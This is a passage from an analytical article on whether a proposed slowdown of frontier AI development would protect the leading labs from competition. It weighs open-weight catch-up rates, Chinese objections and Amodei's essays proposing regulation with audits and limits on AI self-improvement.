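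The companies did not obviously behave like a cartel, which normally restricts supply to raise prices, in the following weeks. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists several competing releases in early October, including an Anthropic model that the company said cost about 75% less to run than its predecessor. But the labs had said they would slow work on their most capable models, and releases of small, cheap ones are little evidence of whether they were doing so.

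Whether slower progress would protect the leaders depends on who has to slow down. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed ones on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, and the frontier was advancing by 14 points a year. If the leaders halved their pace and the open-weight developers kept advancing at 14 points a year, the gap would close in about 14 months. If the open-weight developers also had to slow to half that pace, the leaders would keep their lead.

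This creates a dilemma for supporters of a slowdown. A limit on only the leading American labs would be hard to call protectionist, but developers it did not cover might soon have the most capable models. A limit on all developers would be safer if it worked, but it would also do more to protect the leaders from competition. The dilemma is even harder because American law cannot bind Chinese developers. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily described the proposal as a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list.

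The two sides are closer on who should set the limits. Amodei's September essay called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down. The second essay, in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on both the pace of AI development and the use of AI to improve itself. A law would address the complaint that private companies are making the rules for themselves, but not the charge that the rules favour large companies. Whether they do depends on details such as compliance costs and the size at which a developer has to comply.
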